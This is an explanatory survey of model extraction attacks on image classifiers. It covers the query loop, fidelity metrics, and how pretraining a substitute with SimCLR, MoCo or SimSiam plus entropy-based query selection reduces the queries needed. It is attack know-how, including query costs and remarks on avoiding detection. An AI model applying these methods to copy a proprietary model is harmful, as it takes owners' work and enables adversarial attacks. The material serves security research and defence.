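# Model extraction with fewer queries: pretraining the substitute on unlabelled proxy data and querying high-entropy examples

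## Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack that copies a machine-learning model whose owner keeps it private but lets other people use it. For example, a company might train an image classifier and charge for each prediction through a web interface. A customer sends a picture and gets back a class ("goldfinch"), often with a probability for every possible class, but never sees the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or its training pictures. An attacker with the same access collects answers and trains a second model on them until it behaves much like the first. The model under attack is called the target model, and the copy is called the substitute model.

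The attack also works on text, graphs and other data, but most of the evidence concerns images. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counted 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, 47 of which dealt with image classifiers.

The most obvious reason to copy a model is to avoid paying to use it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that an owner who recovers the cost of training through fees loses that income once a customer can run a copy for free. An attacker can also use the copy's parameters to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. These often produce wrong answers from the target too, which matters if the target filters spam or malware. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add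 that a copy can help an attacker recover private training data.

### The extraction loop

The attacker starts with proxy data, a set of unlabelled examples (such as photographs from the web) from which to draw queries. The attack then runs in a loop.

1. Choose a batch of examples from the proxy data. In the first round this is usually a random draw.
2. Send the batch to the target and record the answers.
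3. Train the substitute on every pair of example and answer collected so far.
4. Use the substitute to choose the next batch, and go back to step 2 until the queries run out.

The query budget, *B*, is the largest number of examples the attacker may send. At the end, the attacker has *B* pairs $(x_i, f(x_i))$, where $f$ is the target, and a substitute $\hat f$ trained on them. Many attacks skip step 4 and send all *B* queries at once. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still treats this one-batch version as the standard setting.

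Machine-learning researchers already called the full loop active learning, in which a program picks the examples that a human expert should label next. In extraction, the target model labels them instead. The expert is supposed to give the true class, but the target gives its own prediction even when it is wrong, and an attacker may well want to copy those mistakes.

Attackers have reason to limit their queries because services charge by the query and often cap daily use. A large volume of queries is also easy to detect, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) noted in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. In an example from Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, an attacker with no money and a free quota of 1,000 queries a day needs three days to collect 3,000 answers.

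### Fidelity and accuracy

There are two ways to score a copy, and they can come apart. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true class. Fidelity, or agreement, is the share on which the substitute and the target give the same top class. For *N* test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat f(x_i)=y_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\}}{N},$$

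where $\#\{\ldots\}$ is the number of test inputs for which the equation in braces holds, and $f(x)$ and $\hat f(x)$ stand for the top classes.

If, out of ten images, the target gets only images 1 and 2 wrong and the substitute gets only images 3 and 4 wrong, each model is 80% accurate. But they give different answers on those four images and agree on the other six, so fidelity is 60%.

That is the lowest possible agreement between two models that are each 80% accurate. If their accuracies are *a* and *b*, both are right, and so agree, on at least $a+b-1$ of the inputs, which here is 60%. A substitute that repeated the target's two errors exactly would have 100% fidelity at the same accuracy. The range of possible fidelity shrinks as the models improve, and two models at 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of inputs. The distinction between accuracy and fidelity therefore matters most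 when the copy or the target is poor, and a copy built from very few answers is likely to be poor.

Which score matters depends on what the copy is for. An attacker who wants to use the service for free cares about accuracy, and would welcome a substitute more accurate than the target. Tramèr and colleagues remark in a footnote that a copy may predict the true classes better than the target while matching it badly. An attacker preparing adversarial examples wants the copy to reproduce the target's behaviour, including its errors. An attacker can also measure fidelity without knowing any true classes, although each measurement uses up queries. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend in the 2025 paper that researchers count those queries in the budget. They also found that many papers report accuracy but not fidelity, which makes attacks hard to compare.

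A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on, because random inputs can miss the regions where real data lie. For one of the decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues copied, a spam classifier, the copy agreed with the original on 100.00% of inputs drawn uniformly at random but on only 87.20% of the test examples.

### What an answer contains

A target model can answer a query with a hard label, which gives only the top class, or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. For a photograph of a husky, the hard label might be "wolf", while the soft label might be 0.55 for wolf, 0.40 for husky and the rest spread over the other classes. Only the soft label shows that the picture lies close to the boundary between two classes.

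For simple models the difference is dramatic. Logistic regression, a classifier for two classes, computes a probability $p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)$ from *d* input features, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. An attacker who sees *p* can undo $\sigma$ and write

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

That is one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown parameters, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to recover them all. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average. When the model returned only hard labels, an older method that searches for points on the decision boundary needed about 2,050 queries, about fifty times as many.

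Nobody solves a modern image network this way. The attacker trains the substitute to reproduce the answers instead, usually by minimising a measure of the distance between the two sets of probabilities. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one image and *K* classes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\log\frac{f_k(x)}{\hat f_k(x)},$$

with $f_k(x)$ and $\hat f_k(x)$ the probabilities that target and substitute give to class *k*. If the target returns only the hard label *y*, every term but one vanishes and what remains is $-\log \hat f_y(x)$. Training then pushes up the probability of one class and has no guidance about the others.

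### What the attacker has to send

Proxy data can be of three kinds. The most favourable is the target's own training data, but it is seldom realistic to assume the attacker has this. More plausibly, the attacker has data related to the target's task, such as public photographs of faces for copying a face recogniser. The third kind is unrelated data in the right format, which for a face recogniser could be any pictures. Proxy data are matched if they resemble the target's training data and unmatched otherwise.

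The distinction between original and task-related data is not sharp. Researchers often split one dataset in half, train the target model on one half and give the attacker the other. Some call the attacker's half original data and others call it task-related, though the setup is identical.

*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) measured how much it matters that the queries resemble the target's training data. The target classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 95.5% accuracy. A substitute trained on the target's answers to CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same larger collection, reached 93.5%. With street-view house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as queries, the best substitute reached 66.6%. With MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, no substitute exceeded 37.2%. These accuracies don't directly measure how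 closely the substitutes agreed with the target, but such large drops make high fidelity unlikely.

Whether unrelated data are enough to copy a model depends on the target, and they are more likely to be enough when the task is easy. Truong and colleagues sent only random inputs to a target that classified house numbers, and their substitute reached more than 84% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues had earlier failed with random noise, though they had only hard labels to work with.

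### From equations to public photographs

Work on the problem dates back to 2005, but the field really began with Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. Besides solving equations, they tried an early form of the loop called adaptive retraining. It splits a budget of *m* queries evenly over *r* rounds. The first round sends random points, and each later round sends points near the substitute's current decision boundary, where the substitute is least certain. On linear models with hard labels, adaptive retraining reached more than 99% agreement with an average of 827 queries, and at small budgets it beat both random queries and the older boundary search.

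Papernot and colleagues applied the loop to deep networks, using hard labels. They trained a substitute on a small set of images, shifted each image slightly in a direction to which the substitute's output was sensitive, and sent the shifted images as new queries, doubling the set each round. Against a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, a substitute that began with 150 MNIST images went from 24.86% accuracy to 81.20% after six rounds. One that began with 100 digits drawn by hand on a trackpad reached 67.00%, using 6,400 labelled images. Both accuracies are low for digit classification, but the substitutes were good enough for making adversarial examples, which was their purpose. The target misclassified up to 84.24% of these examples.

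Both attacks dealt with fairly simple targets. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) reported that the 2016 approach did no better than chance on the larger vision models they wanted to copy. They instead sent the target ordinary photographs from public collections, without knowing its training data or what its classes meant, and trained a substitute on the soft labels it returned. The attack worked even when the substitute's architecture differed from the target's, and they built a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about $30. Learning which images to send reduced the number of queries needed in some settings.

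Part of that success comes from pretraining. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the Knockoff Nets attacker builds the substitute on a publicly available network that somebody else has already trained, so the substitute has learned a good deal about photographs before the first query. It is hard to tell how often other attacks do this. Among the 47 papers on image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found nine that trained the substitute from scratch, seven that started from a trained network, two that tried both and 29 that didn't specify.

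Other attacks use no real images. In the attack by Truong and colleagues, a second network, the generator, turns random noise into images, which both the target and the substitute classify. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which the two disagree, and trains the substitute to match the target's answers. Improving the generator requires knowing how the target's answer would change if the image changed a little. Since the attacker can't look inside the target, they have to send slightly altered images and compare the answers, which takes many queries. The substitute reached 99% of the target's accuracy on house numbers after 2 million queries, and 92% on CIFAR-10 after 20 million.

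*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) also contrasts the millions of queries used by generative attacks with the thousands used by Knockoff Nets. At the lowest price Google allowed in 2016, 50 cents per 1,000 predictions, 20 million queries would cost $10,000, while 50,000 queries, more than most experiments with real images use, would cost $25.

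### Too few answers for a large network

Suppose the budget is even smaller, at a few hundred answers. The most common substitute in the image papers is ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters. Three hundred hard labels over ten classes carry at most $300 \times \log_2 10$, or roughly 1,000 bits of information. An enormous number of parameter settings will reproduce all 300 answers but disagree about almost any other picture. The answers provide no basis for choosing among these settings during training.

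A substitute overfits when it matches the target closely on the examples the attacker queried but agrees with it less on new ones. The natural measure of overfitting is the gap between the two fidelities. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that retraining rests on a "hope" that low error on the queried points carries over to the rest of the target's behaviour. For their small models it mostly did. A network with 2,225 parameters, copied from soft labels, agreed with its target on 98.17% of test inputs after 1,112 queries and on 99.96% after 11,125. But 1,112 queries is about one for every two parameters, and at that rate copying ResNet-18 would take more than 5 million.

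Knockoff Nets used far fewer queries, presumably because a copy doesn't need the target's exact parameters and because a network that already represents photographs well has less to learn from the target's answers. The second reason suggests a way to reduce the number of queries. An attacker can train a network to represent edges, textures and the shapes of objects using unlabelled proxy images, without querying the target. An attack that Zhao et al. published in 2023 builds on this idea and adds a rule for choosing the queries.

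## Learning features from unlabelled proxy data

An image classifier consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into a score for each class. The head is small, often a single layer, so nearly all the parameters are in the encoder, and a few hundred answers from the target are too few to determine them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, train the encoder without querying the target. Their substitute is a ResNet-50, whose encoder outputs 2,048 features for each image.

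The attacker first uses self-supervised pretraining to train an encoder on a task made from the images themselves, such as repairing a damaged picture. This takes computing time but no queries. The attacker then keeps only the encoder, attaches a new head with one output for each of the target's classes, and starts querying the target.

Zhao and colleagues compared four pretraining methods. Two train the network to reconstruct images, and the other two train it to tell images apart.

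### Reconstructing an image

An autoencoder joins an encoder $E$ to a second network, the decoder $D$. An image goes in as a list $x$ of pixel values, the encoder compresses it to the features $E(x)$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from those features alone. Training on *n* images minimises the average squared error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - D(E(x_i))\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\ldots\rVert^2$ adds up the squared differences over all pixels. After training, the attacker discards the decoder.

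Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) point out in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* that an encoder with as many outputs as there are pixel values can just copy the image. The reconstruction error is then zero, but the features are no more useful than the pixels. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, with far fewer features than pixel values. How much a given number of features compresses an image depends on the image's size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 2,048 features compress it about 73-fold. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the same 2,048 features could hold most of it unchanged.

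The denoising autoencoder closes the loophole differently. In the version that Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, introduced, the program picks a fixed share of the input values at random and sets them to zero. The damaged image $\tilde x$ goes in, but the loss compares the output with the undamaged original:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - D(E(\tilde x_i))\rVert^2.$$

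(The 2008 experiments used cross-entropy instead of squared error, which doesn't affect the argument.) Copying now fails, because the missing values aren't in the input. To fill a gap in a bird's wing, the network has to use regularities that hold across many images, such as that edges tend to continue and that feathers repeat. After pretraining, the encoder receives undamaged images.

In the 2010 paper, denoising autoencoders trained on small patches of natural photographs developed edge detectors, but ordinary autoencoders did not.

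### SimCLR: matching two views of one image

Contrastive learning drops the decoder, so it doesn't reconstruct pixels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented one such method, SimCLR, in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*.

1. Take a batch of *n* unlabelled images and make two altered copies, or views, of each one by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. These alterations are called augmentations. The batch now holds 2*n* views.
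2. Pass every view through the encoder to get its features, and pass the features through a small extra network, the projection head, to get a shorter vector *z*. In SimCLR *z* has 128 numbers.
3. Measure how similar each *z* is to every other one, using the cosine of the angle between them. This runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.
4. Adjust both networks so that each view is more similar to its partner (the positive) than to the $2n-2$ views of other images (the negatives).

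After training, the projection head goes and the encoder stays. For a view *i* whose partner is *j*, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\ln\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

The sum runs over all the other views in the batch, including the partner, and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability that a classifier using these similarities would assign to the right partner, so the loss is small when a view is much more similar to its partner than to the other views.

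Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and the similarities are 0.8 to the positive and 0.2 and −0.1 to two negatives. Dividing the similarities by 0.5 gives 1.6, 0.4 and −0.2, whose exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 0.82. The positive's share of the total is 4.95/7.26, or 0.68, so the loss is $-\ln 0.68 \approx 0.38$. If training moves the similarities to 0.9, 0 and −0.2, the exponentials become 6.05, 1 and 0.67, the positive's share rises to 0.78 and the loss falls to about 0.24.

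A lower temperature concentrates the loss more on the negatives that are hardest to tell from the positive. In the first set of numbers, training pushes the negative at 0.2 away 1.8 times as hard as the one at −0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, it would push about 20 times as hard. Chen and colleagues tried four temperatures and got the best features at 0.1.

The formula is best taken from the original SimCLR paper, because Zhao and colleagues print the loss with $\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)$ in every term of the denominator. This makes all the terms equal, so the fraction is $1/(2n-1)$ whatever the encoder does, and training cannot reduce the loss. In the example, the loss would stay at ln 3, about 1.10. The error is presumably in the paper and not in the code, since SimCLR pretraining did help their attack.

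The quality of the features depends heavily on the choice of augmentations. With cropping alone, two crops of one photograph usually have much the same mix of colours, so the network can match them by colour without representing any objects. Colour distortion prevents this and makes the matching task harder, which improves the features. Chen and colleagues found that strong colour distortion helped SimCLR but had no effect on ordinary training with labels, or even harmed it slightly.

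### MoCo and SimSiam

SimCLR takes all its negatives from the current batch, so it needs a large batch to have enough of them. Its default batch size is 4,096 images, and training used 32 to 128 of Google's specialised processors. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduces MoCo, which avoids the need for a large batch by reusing vectors from earlier batches as negatives.

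MoCo also starts from two views of each image. One encoder turns the first view into a vector *q*, and a second encoder turns the other view into a vector $k_+$. The negatives are *M* vectors waiting in a queue, which the second encoder produced for earlier images. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$-\ln\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)}{\exp(q\cdot k_+/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\exp(q\cdot k_i/\tau)},$$

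which has the same form as SimCLR's. The new vectors then join the queue and the oldest ones leave it.

A queue of this kind causes trouble if the second encoder changes quickly, because old and new vectors are then not comparable. MoCo therefore doesn't train the second encoder directly. After each step its parameters $\theta_k$ move a little towards the first encoder's parameters $\theta_q$:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q, \qquad m = 0.999.$$

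Each step closes a thousandth of the gap. With batches of 256 and a queue of 16,384, a vector stays in the queue for 64 steps, and over that time the second encoder closes only about 6% of the gap to a first encoder that stood still. The attacker keeps the first encoder, the one that training updates directly. (Zhao and colleagues swap the two encoders when they explain this formula.)

SimSiam, by Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, does without negatives altogether. That looks impossible at first, since an encoder that gave every image the same vector would match all the views perfectly. SimSiam passes one view's vector $z_1$ through a further small network *P* and compares the result with the other view's vector $z_2$, then does the same with the roles reversed:

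$$-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}(P(z_1), z_2) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sim}(P(z_2), z_1).$$

In each term, training treats the second vector as a fixed number and adjusts only the network that produced the first. With this rule, a classifier built on the features scored 67.7% on a thousand classes. Without it, the vectors collapsed to a constant and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Why this works isn't fully understood, and the authors offer only a hypothesis. SimSiam works with small batches, which suits an attacker with modest hardware. Lee, Han and Lee chose it for *SwiftThief* (2024), a later extraction attack, because in their experience it had done better than SimCLR and MoCo.

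### Why good features save answers

The simplest argument for pretraining is that, if the encoder has already learned useful features, far fewer parameters remain to be learned from the target's answers. A linear head for ten classes has one weight for each pair of feature and class, plus one constant per class. On 2,048 features that makes $2{,}048 \times 10 + 10 = 20{,}490$ parameters. The encoder of a ResNet-50 has more than 23 million, over a thousand times as many.

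Because 20,490 is still far more than a few hundred answers, it also matters how the features arrange the images. If two images have features *h* and *h′* and the head's weights for some class are **w**, their scores for that class differ by $\mathbf{w}\cdot(h-h')$. Images with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same scores, unless the weights are very large. An encoder that places photographs of goldfinches close together lets the substitute apply the target's answer for one of them to the others. The substitute is likely to overfit if the encoder instead scatters them among the sparrows and daisies, because each answer then gives little information about any other image.

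Chen and colleagues used human labels to measure how much pretraining helps. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and then trained it further using the labels of 1% of the images, about 13 per class. The true class was among its five best guesses for 75.5% of test images, compared with 48.4% for a ResNet-50 trained on the same labels without pretraining. With 10% of the labels, the figures were 87.8% and 80.4%, so the advantage of pretraining shrank from 27 points to 7. Pretraining helps most when labels are scarce, as they are for an attacker on a small budget. But these networks had pretrained on more than a million images from the same collection as the test images, and few attackers have proxy data that plentiful and well matched.

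### Freezing the encoder or training it further

Once answers arrive, the attacker can either freeze the pretrained encoder and train only the head, or fine-tune the encoder as well, starting from its pretrained parameters. Zhao and colleagues appear to fine-tune, since their algorithm has no step that freezes any parameters. In each round, it attaches a new head to the original pretrained encoder and trains the combined model on all the answers so far.

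Fine-tuning usually works best when labels are plentiful. Chen and colleagues compared the options for a wide ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using all the training labels of each new dataset. The last column gives the accuracy of the same network without pretraining.

| Dataset | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 95.3% | 98.6% | 96.0% |
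| Caltech-101 (objects) | 93.9% | 94.1% | 72.5% |
| Flowers | 95.0% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Cars (makes and models) | 60.0% | 92.1% | 91.3% |

The row for cars shows the risk of freezing the encoder, which lost by 31 points to a network with no pretraining. Features that separate cars from dogs may not separate one saloon from another, and a linear head can't recover a distinction that the features don't capture. But on Caltech-101, the frozen features were nearly as good as fine-tuned ones and far better than a random start.

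*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports that fine-tuning can do worse than training only a new head on a frozen encoder when the test images differ a lot from the training images. The new head starts with random weights, so its early errors cause large changes to the encoder. These changes shift the features of images like the training examples but mostly leave those of other images alone. The head ends up fitting the shifted features and is less accurate on the other images. An attacker with unmatched proxy data faces this risk because the queried images differ from the ones the target was built for. The paper found that training the head first with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuning the whole model, gave better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

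Even so, fine-tuning remains common. For example, in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained encoders, including SimCLR and a later version of MoCo, on a benchmark with 454 kinds of road sign.

### Pixel detail and content

Some of the four methods produce more useful features than others because their losses penalise different errors. Squared error weights every pixel equally. Suppose a small greyscale picture shows a bird against the sky. If the decoder gets 900 pixels of sky wrong by 0.1 each, that adds $900 \times 0.01 = 9$ to the loss. Getting the 20 pixels of the beak wrong by 0.5 each adds only $20 \times 0.25 = 5$. Recording the exact shade of the sky therefore reduces the loss more than recording the beak does, though the beak may be what identifies the species.

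Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. They split the images into components, ordered by how much of the variation in pixel values each one explains. An autoencoder learns the top components first because they reduce its error most. A classifier given only the top components, which explained 90% of the variation, reached 45% accuracy, while one given only bottom components, which explained 20%, reached 55%. Longer training helps an autoencoder because it eventually learns the lower components. But a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee good features. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, autoencoders with the same error gave accuracies from 50% to almost 90%.

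The problem depends on the images, since Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification need much the same information when images have no background. It also depends on how a denoising autoencoder corrupts its input. They proved that hiding parts of the image can make the features more useful for classification, while adding random Gaussian noise to the pixels can't. The word "denoising" therefore needs care, because the 2008 method deleted parts of the image, while the formula in Zhao and colleagues adds noise to it. Even the masked autoencoder, a strong modern design that hides large patches of the image, depends heavily on fine-tuning. Its ImageNet accuracy rises from about 70% with a frozen encoder to 84% after fine-tuning.

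A contrastive loss does not require the encoder to reconstruct pixels, so the encoder can discard the shade of the sky as long as it keeps enough to match the two views of each image. Why it also groups images by class is less obvious, because training uses no class labels. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the negatives for a goldfinch photograph show other goldfinches, and the loss pushes those away too. The encoder probably still places goldfinches near each other because it relies on features that survive cropping and recolouring, such as the outline of the head or the pattern of the wing, and goldfinches share these features.

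*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves both approaches exactly for linear networks. It finds that contrastive and related methods are preferable when the irrelevant variation in the images is large, and reconstruction when it is small. Both need augmentations that resemble the variation the task ignores, and if the match is too poor, no number of unlabelled images makes up for it. In training with labels, enough labelled examples do compensate for badly chosen augmentations. An attacker with the wrong augmentations therefore can't fix the features by collecting more unlabelled images, and has to use queries instead.

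### When an augmentation removes what the task needs

Some common augmentations are wrong for road signs. The mirror image of "no left turn" is "no right turn", so if pretraining flips images and trains the encoder to give both versions the same features, the encoder learns to ignore the only difference between the two signs. Colour distortion and greyscale do similar harm where colour is part of a sign's meaning. Zhao and colleagues used all three augmentations in their pretraining, and one of their targets was a recogniser of German road signs. Contrastive pretraining helped much less on that target than on everyday photographs. This is consistent with the augmentations doing harm, but they didn't test other augmentations, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

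In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) found that adding flipped copies of road signs to labelled training images lowered recognition by 6.78%. They attribute this mainly to the signs' asymmetry. They also found that severe loss of colour in the test images lowered accuracy by at least 10% for methods that relied on colour, but hardly affected methods that used only brightness. So a sign recogniser can do without colour to some extent, but a substitute that ignores colour may give different predictions from a target that uses it.

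Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how much information an augmentation removes from the learned features. They pretrained MoCo, a contrastive method, with and without random rotation, froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image. Adding rotation to the pretraining augmentations cut the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Object recognition accuracy also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

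The drop to 43.3% is large, but some information about rotation clearly survived. This is partly because SimCLR applies its loss to *z*, the output of the projection head, so the head can discard information that the encoder below it keeps. When Chen and colleagues included rotation among the augmentations, a small network could identify the rotation with 67.6% accuracy from the encoder's features, but only 25.6% from the projection head's output. This is one reason to discard the projection head. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that hue shifts are a standard augmentation even though colour helps to identify birds, so contrastive learning can't owe all its success to ignoring irrelevant features.

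An attacker who knows the target's task can leave out harmful augmentations, and flips are an obvious one to omit for road signs. The choice is harder when the attacker doesn't know what the target's classes mean, as in Knockoff Nets.

### What only the target's answers can supply

The pretrained encoder depends on the proxy images, the training task and chance, but not on the target. An attacker would start from the same encoder whether the target sorts photographs by species or by whether they were taken indoors. The attacker therefore has to learn everything specific to the target from its outputs.

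To match the target, the substitute must also reproduce its mistakes. Suppose the target calls huskies wolves whenever there is snow in the picture. A good encoder may group all huskies together, with or without snow, so after a few answers from pictures without snow, the substitute will label the whole group "husky". It will then be more accurate than the target but agree with it less. To reproduce the error, the attacker needs the target's answers for huskies in snow and an encoder whose features register snow. If a frozen encoder gives two images identical features, any head will give them identical answers, so if the target's answers differ, the substitute must disagree with it on at least one. Fine-tuning the encoder can lift this limit, but it requires more answers from the target.

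For the same reason, pretraining doesn't reveal exactly where the target's boundaries are. It might place clear huskies at one end of a range and clear wolves at the other, with doubtful animals in between. Querying the target on one animal from each end is enough to name the two groups, but more queries at the ends would reveal almost nothing about where the target switches from "husky" to "wolf". To find that point, the attacker has to query the doubtful animals.

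## Choosing queries by entropy

A one-dimensional example shows how many queries an attacker can save by choosing them. Suppose the target labels numbers between 0 and 1 as "husky" below some threshold and "wolf" above it, and the attacker wants to locate the threshold to within 0.001. The first query is 0.5. If the label is "husky", the threshold must be higher, so the next query is 0.75. Each query halves the interval that contains the threshold, and after ten queries it is 1/1,024 wide. Most random queries fall outside this interval, where the label is already known. After *n* random queries, the nearest one on either side of the threshold is on average about 1/*n* away, so the attacker needs about 1,000.

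In the example, a substitute trained on the answers so far is least certain near the middle of the remaining interval, which is where the search queries next. Entropy-based sampling is meant to choose images in the same way. The attacker runs the substitute on all the proxy data, ranks the images by how uncertain its predictions are, and sends the most uncertain ones to the target. The ranking uses no queries because it needs only the substitute.

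### What the theory proves

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) proves that savings like this carry over from active learning to extraction. If a learning algorithm that makes up its own queries can use *q* of them to approximate any model in some family to within an error $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, then an attacker can extract any target in that family with the same error, probability and number of queries. To do this, the attacker runs the algorithm and sends its queries to the target.

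Learning a linear classifier with *d* inputs to error rate $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ answers (ignoring logarithms) with random examples, but only about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with a good active learner. In one experiment, 900 hard labels costing $0.09 were enough to recover a linear classifier with 64 inputs almost perfectly.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also copied kernel support vector machines, which are classifiers with curved boundaries. Their attack generated random points, queried the one closest to the substitute's boundary, retrained the substitute and repeated. On a census dataset, it was slightly more accurate than the adaptive retraining of Tramèr and colleagues and needed 48 queries instead of 10,901. On three other datasets, it used 82% to 91% fewer queries but was 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate. Some of the reduction came from searching for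 the boundary on the substitute, because the older method used queries for that search.

None of this guarantees that an attacker will need fewer queries to extract a deep network. The theory requires tracking which candidate models are still consistent with the answers, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues call very complicated for a deep network and leave to future work. The proof also assumes the attacker can make up any input, whereas an attacker with a fixed set of photographs may have none near the point they want to query.

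Even for simple models, the saving depends on the target. Suppose the target labels every point on the line "husky" except those in one interval of width 0.001, which it labels "wolf". Until a query lands in that interval, every answer is "husky", so the attacker has no hint of where to look. They may need about 1,000 queries, however well they choose them.

Attackers also use active learning for other purposes. For example, *ALDEN* (2026) uses it to extract private data from systems that retrieve documents before answering a question.

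### Measuring uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. If the substitute gives an image the probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_K$ for the *K* classes, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is about 1.10.

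Margin sampling is a common alternative. It looks only at the gap between the two most likely classes and queries the images for which the gap is smallest. The two rules can disagree:

| Predicted probabilities | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

An attacker with two queries left would send the bottom two images if they chose by entropy. If they chose by margin, they would replace the image at 0.60 with the one at 0.50, because its top two classes are almost tied.

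Margin seems closer than entropy to what fidelity measures, because fidelity depends only on the top class, which could easily be wrong when two classes are nearly tied. Margin and entropy rank examples in the same order when there are two classes, but they differ more as the number of classes grows. Suppose there are 100 classes and the substitute gives one of them a probability of 0.60 and spreads the other 0.40 evenly over the rest. The entropy is 2.51, although the top class is far more probable than any other. An even split between two of the 100 classes has an entropy of only 0.69.

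### Entropy against random choice

*ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) was the main early test of entropy-based sampling on deep networks. The image targets classified handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German road signs. The proxy data were 100,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, and the target returned hard labels. The substitute had the same architecture as the target and started from random weights, without pretraining. When allowed 10,000 queries, the attacker used 2,000 to check the substitute during training, drew 1,000 at random as a first batch, and chose the remaining 7,000 in ten rounds of 700.

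Entropy did only slightly better than random sampling on images. Across three image targets and five budgets from 10,000 to 30,000 queries, it beat random sampling in 9 of 15 comparisons, and its average fidelity was 0.4 points higher. Its largest shortfall was on road signs with 15,000 queries, where it reached 73.92% and random sampling reached 77.71%. It did better on text, beating random sampling in 14 of 15 comparisons. An earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), includes a fourth image target, a classifier of small greyscale pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Entropy beat random sampling on that target at every budget, by 5 to 11 points.

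Differences of a point or two may be chance, because each result is a single figure with no measure of spread, and fidelity sometimes fell when the budget rose. The type of label returned mattered far more than the selection rule. With 10,000 queries, soft labels raised the best fidelity from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on road signs.

Entropy sampling did worse in a later comparison. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) copied four image classifiers with 30,000 hard-label queries each, drawn from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For all four, substitutes trained on queries chosen by ActiveThief's entropy rule had fidelity 1.6 to 4.9 points lower than those trained on random queries.

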